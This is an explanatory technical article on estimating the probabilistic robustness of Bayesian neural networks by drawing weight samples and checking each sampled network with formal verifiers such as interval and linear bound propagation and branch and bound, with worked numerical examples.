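# Estimating the local robustness of Bayesian neural networks by verifying sampled networks

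## Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples

A Bayesian neural network (BNN, an abbreviation sometimes also used for binarized neural networks) has weights that follow a probability distribution instead of taking fixed values. Researchers use BNNs when they need some indication of how far to trust a prediction. Like other neural networks, BNNs can go wrong on inputs that someone has altered very slightly, so people who rely on them need a way to measure their robustness. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) proposed drawing many sets of weights, checking each resulting network with a formal verification tool, and counting how many are robust.

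### Weights, prior and posterior

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. We write w for all the weights in the network and f^w for the function they define. In a classifier, f^w(x) has one score per class, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

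Given training data D, a set of inputs with their correct labels, ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights w under which the network assigns those labels the highest probability. That probability, p(D | w), is the likelihood of w. Quite different weights may fit the data about equally well, but training returns only one setting and no information about the others.

Bayesian inference keeps all of them, each with its due share. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data come in (often an independent Gaussian for each weight), and updates it by Bayes' rule:

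p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data are taken into account. To predict the label y of a new input x, a BNN averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Suppose a BNN's weights had only three possible settings, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three resulting networks gave an image probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of showing a seven rather than a one. The BNN averages these, weighted by the posterior, and gives "seven" a probability of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. It therefore classifies the image as a seven, even though the third network, with a fifth of the posterior probability, gives "one" a probability of 0.9. Real weights vary continuously, so the average runs over infinitely many networks, as *Weight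 Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out. In practice, people use a finite number of draws. The benchmark in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a Python package for handling uncertainty in machine learning, uses 100.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the intractability of the exact posterior to its denominator p(D), the integral of p(D | w) · p(w) over every possible setting of the weights. The integral has no closed formula because the network has non-linear layers, and computing it by brute force is also infeasible. One of the networks that Cardelli and colleagues tested, a small one for telling two traffic signs apart, has more than four million weights, so trying just ten values for each would take more than 10^4,000,000 evaluations. The posterior also has many separate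 peaks, and Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, describe finding them all by sampling as generally intractable.

People can draw weights from an approximate posterior q. Fixing the weights to one such draw gives a deterministic network, called the sampled network, which always produces the same output for the same input.

### Three ways to draw weights

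Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights by moving through weight space. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares this to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. For a Bayesian posterior, the height of the surface at w is −log[p(w) · p(D | w)], so good weights lie in the valleys. Each round gives the puck a random push, follows its path for a number of small steps, and accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H is the puck's height plus its kinetic energy. If the path were computed exactly, H would stay the same and HMC would accept every end point. In practice the steps introduce a little error. In one of Neal's examples, H rises by 0.41 along the path, which gives an acceptance probability of exp(−0.41), or 0.66. After a rejection, the old weights count again as the next draw. HMC does not need p(D), which would only shift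 the whole surface up or down by a constant. HMC assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, and its samples approach the posterior in the long run. In a finite run, however, it has difficulty moving from one valley to another, according to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026).

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and searches the family for the member q closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here too p(D) contributes only a constant, and what remains for the computer to minimise, as Blundell and colleagues set it out, is

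KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)].

The first term keeps q close to the prior, and the second favors a good fit to the data. Training must learn twice as many parameters as for an ordinary network, because each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Sampling a trained network then takes little compute, since it only requires drawing a standard Gaussian random number z for each weight and setting the weight to μ + σz. The samples are independent of each other.

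Monte Carlo dropout samples weights using dropout, an already widely used training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network to reduce over-fitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training a network this way in effect fits a distribution q to the posterior of a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Under q, each column of each weight matrix independently either keeps its trained values or is set to zero at random. Drawing weights therefore means leaving dropout on after training and randomly choosing again which columns to set to zero. Unlike ordinary prediction, a robustness check requires this choice to stay fixed while a verifier examines the sampled network, because a new choice for every input would produce a different network at every point.

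The choice among the three matters, since each can yield a different q from the same data.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image classifier's prediction by adding a perturbation too small for people to notice, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data, which is a reason to doubt that averaging over many networks is a defence in itself. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

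In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for a convolutional network with random Gaussian weights, a single step of gradient descent on the input flips the network's decision with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of that step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's Euclidean norm and d is its number of entries. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this is about 1/28 of the input's norm, times a constant that depends on the architecture. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and it covers only untrained networks. But a draw from a suitably scaled Gaussian prior is such a network, so a BNN with this prior starts out fragile, and any robustness it has must come from the data and the training.

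To say that a network is robust around an input, one first fixes an input region T and a safe set S of acceptable outputs. The network with weights w is locally robust if

for all x′ in T: f^w(x′) lies in S.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use the most common version. Their T contains every image that differs from a given test image by at most ε in each pixel, and an output is acceptable if its highest-scoring class is the same as for the original image. T can be defined differently for other threats. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) also covers patches, where an attacker can change the pixels inside one small rectangle to any values but can't change the rest of the image.

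Whether a network is locally robust at a given input can depend heavily on its particular weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that differed only in their random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network. At ε = 0.007, it proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. Part of that spread may come from the verifier, which had five minutes per image and may have timed out more often on some networks than on others. The ten networks were also not sampled from a posterior. Still, the result suggests that verifying one set of weights is not enough to establish the robustness of a BNN, which has a distribution over weights.

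### Why testing points is not enough

Testing points of T can show that a network is not robust, since one unacceptable output is enough, but no number of acceptable outputs can prove that it is robust. T contains infinitely many points, and the bad ones may fill only a tiny part of it.

Adversarial examples can make up a tiny fraction of T, even for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum of 784 pixels, where the weights all have the same size a but differ in sign, and T allows each pixel to move by up to ε. The worst point in T moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the sum by 784aε. If flipping the decision takes half this shift, T contains adversarial examples. But a random point of T moves about as many pixels in the helpful direction as in the harmful one, so the effects nearly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard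 bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that a uniformly random point of T flips the decision is at most e^(−98), which is below 10^(−42), so a billion random tests would almost certainly find no adversarial examples.

An attack that follows the gradient would find the bad corner of this T in one step. On a deep network, the gradient changes from place to place and the search can miss an adversarial example, so a failed attack does not prove robustness either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey, distinguishes heuristics such as gradient-based search from exact optimisation and formal verification, which can give guarantees that cover every case. A verifier does this by analysing T as a whole, for example by computing bounds on all the outputs that inputs in T can produce. This can take a lot of computing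 time because robustness verification is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

### The procedure in outline

Random sampling can estimate what share of the weight distribution consists of robust networks, but it cannot show that a given network is robust, because the property has to hold at every input, however rare the exceptions. Cardelli and colleagues therefore sample the weights and use a verifier for the inputs. The method repeatedly draws a weight vector, independently each time, from the approximate posterior q and fixes it, which gives a sampled network. The verifier checks whether this network's outputs stay in S for all inputs in T, and the method records 1 for robust and 0 for not robust. The share of 1s estimates the probability that a network drawn from q is robust on T. (Cardelli and colleagues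 count the violations instead, which gives one minus the same number.) The user chooses an error bound θ and a failure probability γ in advance, and sampling continues until there are enough results to guarantee that the estimate differs from the true probability by more than θ with probability at most γ.

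## What the robustness probability means

The robustness probability is the chance that a network drawn from the approximate posterior q is locally robust. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, wrote it as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ q ( for all x in T: f^w(x) lies in S ).

Only the weights are random, and the set T has no distribution over its points. Researchers also call P_safe "probabilistic safety" or "probabilistic robustness".

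In the earlier example, the BNN had only three possible networks, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They gave an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively, of showing a seven rather than a one. Let S contain the outputs that give "seven" a higher probability than "one". The third network fails at the image itself, so P_safe is at most 0.8. Suppose the second network's probability for "seven" drops to 0.4 at some image in T, while the first network's stays above 0.5 throughout T. Then only the first network passes, and P_safe is 0.5. P_safe does not depend on how far the other two networks fall below 0.5, or at how many images.

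### The set of safe weights

Whether a network passes depends only on its weights. One can therefore collect all the weight vectors that pass in a set

H = { w : f^w(x) lies in S for every x in T },

and P_safe is the share of q that falls inside H:

P_safe(T, S) = ∫_H q(w) dw.

The robustness probability is therefore a kind of volume in weight space, measured by q. For a real network, H has a complicated shape in thousands or millions of dimensions, and nobody can write it down. Sampling avoids this problem because it only requires checking whether a particular w belongs to H, which a verifier can do.

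S is usually simpler. Wicker and colleagues assume that it is defined by a finite number of linear inequalities on the network's final scores. In a regression problem, S can be an interval. For example, they train a BNN on noisy samples of y = x³ and use T = [−0.2, 0.2] and S = [−5, 5]. For a classifier of handwritten digits, "seven has the highest score" is nine inequalities, one for each rival digit. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a single inequality, which compares the correct class with one rival. Nine such results, one for each rival, give only a range for the probability that the full property holds. If each rival outscores seven somewhere in T for 1% of the networks, then between 1% and 9% of the networks fail, depending on how much these groups of networks overlap.

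### A case with a known answer

With just two weights, it is possible to calculate P_safe exactly. Batten and colleagues use a two-weight network to draw a picture of H for the single input x = 1, and a small change gives the example a proper input region. Let

f^w(x) = w2 · ReLU(w1 · x),

where w1 and w2 are independent standard normal variables. Let T be the interval [0.9, 1.1], and let an output be acceptable if it is at most 1.

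Every x in T is positive, so ReLU(w1 · x) equals x · max(w1, 0), and the network computes x times the constant w2 · max(w1, 0). If this constant is zero or negative, the output never rises above 0 and the network is safe. If it is positive, the output grows with x and peaks at x = 1.1. The network is therefore safe exactly when

w2 · max(w1, 0) ≤ 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

For this tiny network the inequality does the whole job of a verifier. Here are three draws:

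| w1 | w2 | w2 · max(w1, 0) | Largest output on T | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | robust |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.792 | robust |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.045 | not robust |

The network in the bottom row would have passed a test at the centre of T, where its output is 0.95. It fails only for x above 1.053.

To find P_safe, picture the plane of all pairs (w1, w2). Half of the probability lies where w1 is negative, and all of that is safe. Another quarter lies where w1 is positive and w2 negative, which is safe too. In the remaining quarter both weights are positive, and the safe part is the region under the curve w1 · w2 = 0.909. The product z of two independent standard normal variables has the density K₀(|z|)/π, where K₀ is a standard special function, a modified Bessel function. A positive product comes from two positive weights as often as from two negative ones,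 so only half of this density counts:

P_safe = 3/4 + (1/2π) ∫ K₀(z) dz, with z running from 0 to 1/1.1,

which is 0.750 + 0.191 = 0.941. About one draw in seventeen gives an unsafe network. If T had contained only the point x = 1, P_safe would have been 0.948.

Even in this example, H is not convex. The weights (0.1, 9) and (9, 0.1) are both safe, since their product is 0.9, but the point halfway between them, (4.55, 4.55), has a product of almost 21 and is unsafe. Verifying only the network with the mean weights would not reveal the 5.9% of networks that fail. The mean weights are (0, 0), so that network outputs 0 everywhere and a verifier would correctly find it robust.

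### A bounded change or an unchanged label

Cardelli and colleagues compared each output with the network's output at the test input x*, instead of using a fixed safe set. They used two versions of this comparison, one for the softmax probabilities and one for the class label.

In the softmax version, a network violates the property if its vector of class probabilities, σ(f^w(x)), can move by more than a chosen amount δ:

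p₁ = Prob( there is an x in T with |σ(f^w(x*)) − σ(f^w(x))| > δ ).

The bars stand for a norm or a seminorm. A seminorm may ignore some entries, so it can be used to track the probability of a single class. T only has to be bounded, so it need not contain x*, and it may be a set of inputs that a known attack produces.

The softmax version compares each sampled network with its own output at x*, so a network can count as robust even if its prediction is wrong. For example, the network that gave the seven a probability of only 0.1 would be robust for δ = 0.05 if that probability stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 throughout T. The same network fails with the fixed safe set, which requires seven to be more probable than one. A high robustness probability in the softmax version therefore does not measure whether the predictions are correct. The formula with H still applies if H is now the set of weights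 for which the output changes by no more than δ.

The label version is about the class the model assigns, and here Cardelli and colleagues treat the label as random. The label m(x*) equals class h with a probability equal to the average of σ_h(f^w(x*)) over the weights, and

p₂ = Prob( there is an x in T with m(x) ≠ m(x*) ).

Treating the label as random makes sense for an ambiguous input, such as a handwritten digit that half of all readers would take for a one and half for a seven. More training data can resolve uncertainty about the weights, called model uncertainty, but it can't remove the noise in the labels, called data uncertainty. The softmax version reflects only model uncertainty, while the label version reflects both.

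This addition can change the result completely. Suppose that every sampled network gives "seven" a probability of 0.55 and "one" 0.45, at x* and at every other point of T. Nothing moves, so p₁ is zero for any δ. To estimate p₂, Cardelli and colleagues draw a label for x* along with each set of weights, look for the input in T at which that label is least likely, and check the property there. If the label at that input is simply the class with the higher score, the two labels differ whenever the draw for x* came out as "one", which happens with probability 0.45. If the label there is another independent draw, they differ with probability 2 · 0.55 · 0.45 = 0.495. Either way the BNN counts as unsafe almost half of the time, although no perturbation has any effect on it. (Drawing a fresh label independently at every point of T would make no sense, because among infinitely many draws a different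 label would almost surely turn up.)

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses both measures but redefines the label as the class with the highest score. The BNN that outputs 0.55 everywhere then has p₂ = 0. The paper still describes p₂ as covering the noise in the data, but once the scores determine the label, the weights are the only source of randomness. The new definition is also closer to what most people mean by robustness, which is that the predicted class stays the same.

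The two versions are similar when the predictions are fairly confident. Cardelli and colleagues ran both on the same images and found that the label version behaves roughly like the softmax version with a built-in δ, about as large as the change that causes a misclassification. With two classes, if a network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9, that probability has to fall by 0.4 before the prediction changes, but from 0.6 it only has to fall by 0.1. So the built-in δ differs from one sampled network to the next.

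Since p₁ and p₂ measure the probability of a violation, the matching robustness probabilities are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, with the same error bound θ. Violation and robustness probabilities are easy to confuse here because Cardelli and colleagues call their algorithm's output a robustness probability, although it measures violations. They also use η for the largest acceptable violation probability, whereas later papers use it for the smallest acceptable P_safe.

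### The order of the quantifiers

In P_safe, the words "for all x in T" stand inside the probability. One draws a network first, and then that one network has to be right at every input. Moving these words outside gives another quantity, the smallest pointwise probability. For each input x, take the share of networks that are right at x, and then take the lowest of these shares. Wicker and colleagues show that P_safe can never be larger:

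P_safe(T, S) ≤ inf over x in T of Prob over w ~ q ( f^w(x) lies in S ).

For any input x₀ in T, a network that is right at all of T is also right at x₀. The networks in H are therefore among those that are right at x₀, so their total probability can't be larger. This holds for every x₀, including the worst one. The proof in the paper's appendix drops a negation, but the inequality is correct.

P_safe measures robustness against an attacker who sees the sampled network before choosing an input. Cardelli and colleagues followed this approach when they tested their BNNs with gradient attacks instead of a verifier, computing a separate attack for each sampled network. The smallest pointwise probability measures robustness against an attacker who has to choose the input before the network is sampled.

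In the two-weight example, the order does not matter. The share of networks with an acceptable output is 0.955 at x = 0.9 and falls to 0.941 at x = 1.1, which equals P_safe because x = 1.1 is the worst input for every network that has a bad input. In general, different networks fail at different inputs, and the lowest share at any input can then exceed P_safe by almost 1. For example, if each of a hundred equally likely networks fails at one point of T where the other ninety-nine are right, then at least 99% of the networks are right at every input, but P_safe is 0 because every network fails somewhere in T.

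The inequality can sometimes make verification unnecessary, because estimating the share of correct networks at one input takes only ordinary predictions. If just 70% of the sampled networks are right at some x₀ in T, then P_safe is no higher than about 0.7, and there's little point in running the verifier to find out whether it is 0.95. But if the share at x₀ is 99%, P_safe could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.99.

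### Robust networks and robust decisions

Since a BNN normally averages over its weights before it decides, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define a separate property for the averaged decision, called decision robustness. The decision ŷ(x) is the answer with the smallest expected loss. If every misclassification is equally bad, this is the class with the highest average probability, and in a regression problem with squared error it is the average output. The decision is robust if

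for all x in T: ŷ(x) lies in S.

This is a yes-or-no statement about the whole BNN, while P_safe is a number between 0 and 1. Two examples, each with two classes, show that neither determines the other.

Suppose a BNN consists of three equally likely networks. Each gives the right class a probability of 0.9 over most of T, but this probability drops to 0.2 near one point, and the three points are far apart. Every network fails somewhere in T, so P_safe is 0. But wherever one network fails, the other two are right, and the average probability of the right class is at least (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.67. The BNN therefore decides correctly on all of T, although an estimate of P_safe would suggest that it is not robust at all.

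Now suppose two of the three networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 at every point of T, and the third gives it 0.01. Two thirds of the networks are robust, so P_safe is 0.67. But the third network lowers the average probability to (0.51 + 0.51 + 0.01)/3 = 0.34, so the BNN gives the wrong answer everywhere in T.

The problem in this example arises because the safe set S only requires the right class to have a probability above one half. Suppose S instead requires a probability above some level a. At any input in T, a share of at least P_safe of the networks then gives the right class a probability above a, and the rest give it at least zero. The average is therefore at least a · P_safe. The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues proves a similar inequality for a general network output using Markov's inequality. That step requires outputs that are never negative, so it works for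 probabilities but not for raw scores.

With two classes, the decision is therefore robust whenever a · P_safe is greater than one half. If 80% of the networks keep the probability of the right class above 0.9 throughout T, the average probability of that class is at least 0.72 everywhere in T, so no input in T can change the decision. In the example with 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01, where a = 0.5, the bound is only 0.33 and the true average was 0.34. With that a, no value of P_safe below 1 would be enough to guarantee robustness.

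The average can also support statements that P_safe doesn't suit well. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues examined a BNN that distinguishes speed limit signs from warning signs. For a photograph of a 50 km/h sign, they proved that the average probability of "speed limit" stays at 0.81 or more for every image within 2/255 of the original in each pixel. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class's average probability reaches 0.75 anywhere in such a region, so the BNN stays unsure, as it should. The individual networks may still be confident. If half of them give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the average is 0.5 only because they disagree.

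Decision robustness refers to the exact average over the posterior, which a BNN in use only approximates. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026) points out that people usually take the same fixed number of draws for every input, with no guarantee that this is accurate enough for each prediction. If the exact average is 0.51, the average of a hundred draws can easily fall below one half. A proof that the exact decision is robust by a thin margin may therefore not apply to the decision the system actually makes. The method in that paper keeps drawing until its bounds on the exact average settle the decision, which takes more draws for harder inputs.

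Which of the two properties matters depends on how the BNN is used. If a system draws one network and acts on its output, P_safe is the probability that this network is robust throughout T. If the system averages the predictions of many networks, decision robustness is more directly relevant, and P_safe describes the individual networks being averaged. Cardelli and colleagues state explicitly that their measures precede any decision procedure and do not depend on one.

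### Random weights and random inputs

A different line of work also goes by the name of probabilistic verification, but there the network is fixed and the input is random. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, take a network f with known weights and a random input X and determine whether

Prob( f(X) > 0 ) ≥ η.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a fixed network's output is acceptable when Gaussian noise disturbs its input. It mentions BNN verification as a separate line of research.

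The two kinds of probability can differ greatly for the same network. In the two-weight example, the output of the draw (1.9, 0.5) exceeds 1 only for x above 1.053. If x is uniformly distributed over [0.9, 1.1], this network gives an acceptable output with probability 0.76, yet it counts as 0 in the estimate of P_safe. The difference was more drastic for the linear classifier with 784 pixels, because random noise almost never flips its decision but an attacker easily can. The probability over inputs is the right measure for a sensor that adds random noise, but it is far too optimistic if an attacker chooses the input.

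If both the weights and the input are random, and the input always falls in T, the probability of an acceptable output is an average of the pointwise probabilities. It is therefore at least as large as the smallest of them, which is at least P_safe. In the two-weight example with uniform x, it lies between 0.941 and 0.955. Estimating this probability gives only an upper limit on P_safe, however many random inputs are used.

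Gaussian distributions cause a similar difficulty in both settings because they are unbounded. Very large noise is improbable but possible, so Li and colleagues restrict the input to a bounded region that holds nearly all of the probability, for instance more than 99.999%. With P_safe, T is already bounded, but the weights may be Gaussian, and then q gives some probability to every region of weight space, including regions full of very bad networks. In the two-weight example, P_safe stays below 1 however small one makes T around x = 1, because the product of the weights can always be too large. The same holds for practically any BNN with Gaussian weights, because the last layer of a sampled network can add a huge constant to the score of a wrong class. Monte Carlo dropout is an exception, since it has only finitely many possible networks, and P_safe is 1 if all of them are robust. With Gaussian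 weights, an estimate of 1 means only that none of the networks drawn so far was unsafe.

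## Verifying one sampled network

Estimating P_safe requires checking each sampled network for robustness, which any verifier for ordinary networks can do. The verifier returns "robust", "not robust" or, if it runs out of time, "undecided".

### The smallest margin

Suppose S requires class c to have the highest score. The margin of the sampled network at an input x is the lead of class c over its closest rival,

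m(x) = min over j ≠ c of ( f_c^w(x) − f_j^w(x) ).

The network is robust exactly when the smallest margin over all x in T is positive. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states local robustness in this form, with c as the class that the network itself gives to the test image. With a fixed safe set, c is instead the same for every sampled network. A sampled network that misclassifies the test image then has a negative margin there, so one ordinary prediction is enough to show that it is not robust.

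The ReLUs make the smallest margin hard to find. A ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, which a computer can quickly minimise under linear constraints. But if k ReLUs could each be on or off somewhere in T, there are up to 2^k combinations, which is more than 10^15 for k = 50.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether T contains a counterexample (an input where the property fails) is NP-complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues for this result. The problem is in NP because, given the right on/off pattern, a linear program can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because 3-SAT can be translated into it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false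 values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or d".

The SAT ReLU benchmark does this translation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its networks, which have r + 2v hidden units for a formula with v variables and r clauses. In one construction of this size, each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "a or not b or d" becomes the unit ReLU(b − a − d), which for inputs of 0 and 1 equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all of these quantities zero exists only if the formula has a solution. If the property forbids such inputs, the network is robust exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast would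 also solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. The benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools in the 2026 competition solved all of them.

### Interval bounds

A verifier can compute a lower bound on the minimum instead of the exact value. A positive bound proves that the network is robust, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

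Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such a bound. It starts with the range of each input over T and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. The lowest value of a weighted sum uses the lower end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the upper end for each input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the resulting range with zero. The computation takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

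Its weakness is that it treats the units of a layer as if they could vary independently. Consider a network with one input and two identical hidden units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with T = [−1, 1],

and let an output be acceptable if |y| ≤ 0.5. The output is always 0, so the network is robust. But each hidden unit has the range [0, 1], and interval bound propagation allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1. It therefore gives y the range [−1, 1], and the verdict is undecided.

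### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. The tool α,β-CROWN is built on it, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a tutorial. The method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from ℓ to u, and ℓ is negative and u positive, then

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

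for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z can't change sign, no approximation is necessary, since the ReLU is simply z or 0.

The method then works backwards from the output. It writes the lead over one rival as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, it replaces every ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and every ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs of these ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before, so the method can substitute those sums and repeat the step. At the input layer it arrives at

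f_c^w(x) − f_j^w(x) ≥ a · x + b for all x in T,

where a is a vector and b a number. If T is a box, the minimum of the right-hand side is easy to find: take the lower end of each input whose coefficient in a is positive and the upper end of the others. The lines require a range [ℓ, u] for every ReLU, which the verifier obtains beforehand by applying the same procedure to the ReLU's input as if it were the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

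A linear classifier has no ReLUs to enclose, so the bound is exact. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, a single pass gives the worst case.

In the network with two identical units, the range of both ReLU inputs is [−1, 1], so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The lower bound on y is

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − ½)x − ½,

and its minimum over T is −½ − |α − ½|. With α = 0 or α = 1 this is −1, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½ it is −0.5, and by symmetry the upper bound is 0.5, which is just enough to prove that |y| ≤ 0.5. The choice of slope can therefore decide the verdict. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α,β-CROWN is free to search for good slopes by gradient ascent, which is what the α in its name refers to.

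### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and compute bounds for each. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs are on, and the linear method computes y = x − x = 0. For x between −1 and 0, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0, which completes the proof that y is exactly 0 over the whole range.

| Method | Bounds on y | Verdict for \|y\| ≤ 0.5 |
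|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | undecided |
| Intervals, cut at 0 | [−1, 1] | undecided |
| Linear, α = 0 or 1 | [−1, 1] | undecided |
| Linear, α = ½ | [−0.5, 0.5] | robust |
| Linear, cut at 0 | [0, 0] | robust |

The cut alone doesn't help the interval method, which still subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] on the right half. Cutting the right half again at 0.5 would narrow the bounds to [−0.5, 0.5], but no finite number of cuts would let the method prove y = 0.

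Branch and bound repeats this cutting automatically. It computes a bound for the whole problem, splits the problem in two if the bound is negative, and continues until every part has a positive bound or it finds a counterexample. Li and colleagues describe splitting the input region either along its longest side or along the side where |a_i| times the length is greatest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once. Splitting the input works well for controllers with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image once would produce 2^784 boxes.

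With images, verifiers therefore usually split on a ReLU, assuming in one part that its input is at least zero and in the other that it is negative, so that the ReLU is linear in both. In Ren and colleagues' pseudocode, a network with K ReLUs needs at most K splits along any path, because after that nothing is left to approximate. This makes the method complete, although the number of parts can reach 2^K. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for additional adjustable numbers used to include the assumptions about split ReLUs in the linear bounds.

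*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden layers, and its output plus 2.5 must never be negative. The first lower bound on this sum is −2.1, but the counterexample suggested by the bounding step is a false alarm, because that input satisfies the property. The verifier splits on a ReLU, gets a negative bound and a false alarm in both parts, and splits each again. Two of the four new parts have a bound of 0.4, which proves them safe. The third has a bound of −0.3 and another false alarm. The last has a bound of −1.4, and its suggested input violates the property, so the verdict is "not robust" after seven bound computations.

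Zhang and colleagues avoid two of the seven by first splitting the part with the lower bound, where a counterexample is more likely. On 690 problems with images of digits and everyday objects, their method was up to 80 times as fast as existing tools. The gain comes mainly from networks that are not robust, because a proof of robustness has to cover every part, whatever the order. For a BNN, this ordering should therefore help most when P_safe is low and many draws have counterexamples. Ren and colleagues also speed up proofs. They found that the bound nearly always rises from one split to the next, so they split several ReLUs at once and skip the steps in between, which cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

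### Attacks as one-sided checks

α,β-CROWN usually begins with an attack, because a counterexample makes all further work unnecessary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss at the test input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from many starting points, and after each step moves the input back into T if it has left it. If the attack fails, α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds without splitting. Only if these are inconclusive does it start branch and bound, which runs until a time limit.

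An attack can refute robustness but can't prove it. Szász and colleagues note that a search that returns "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example will be right about every robust network, but its "robust" verdicts are unreliable.

How often attacks miss a counterexample depends on the network. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found all 662 counterexamples that the best tools found on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and all 33 on a benchmark of image classifiers. But it found none on SoundnessBench, whose designers train networks to have counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The first two results may overstate PGD's effectiveness, since the best tools use similar attacks and 40 of the 200 image problems remained unsolved.

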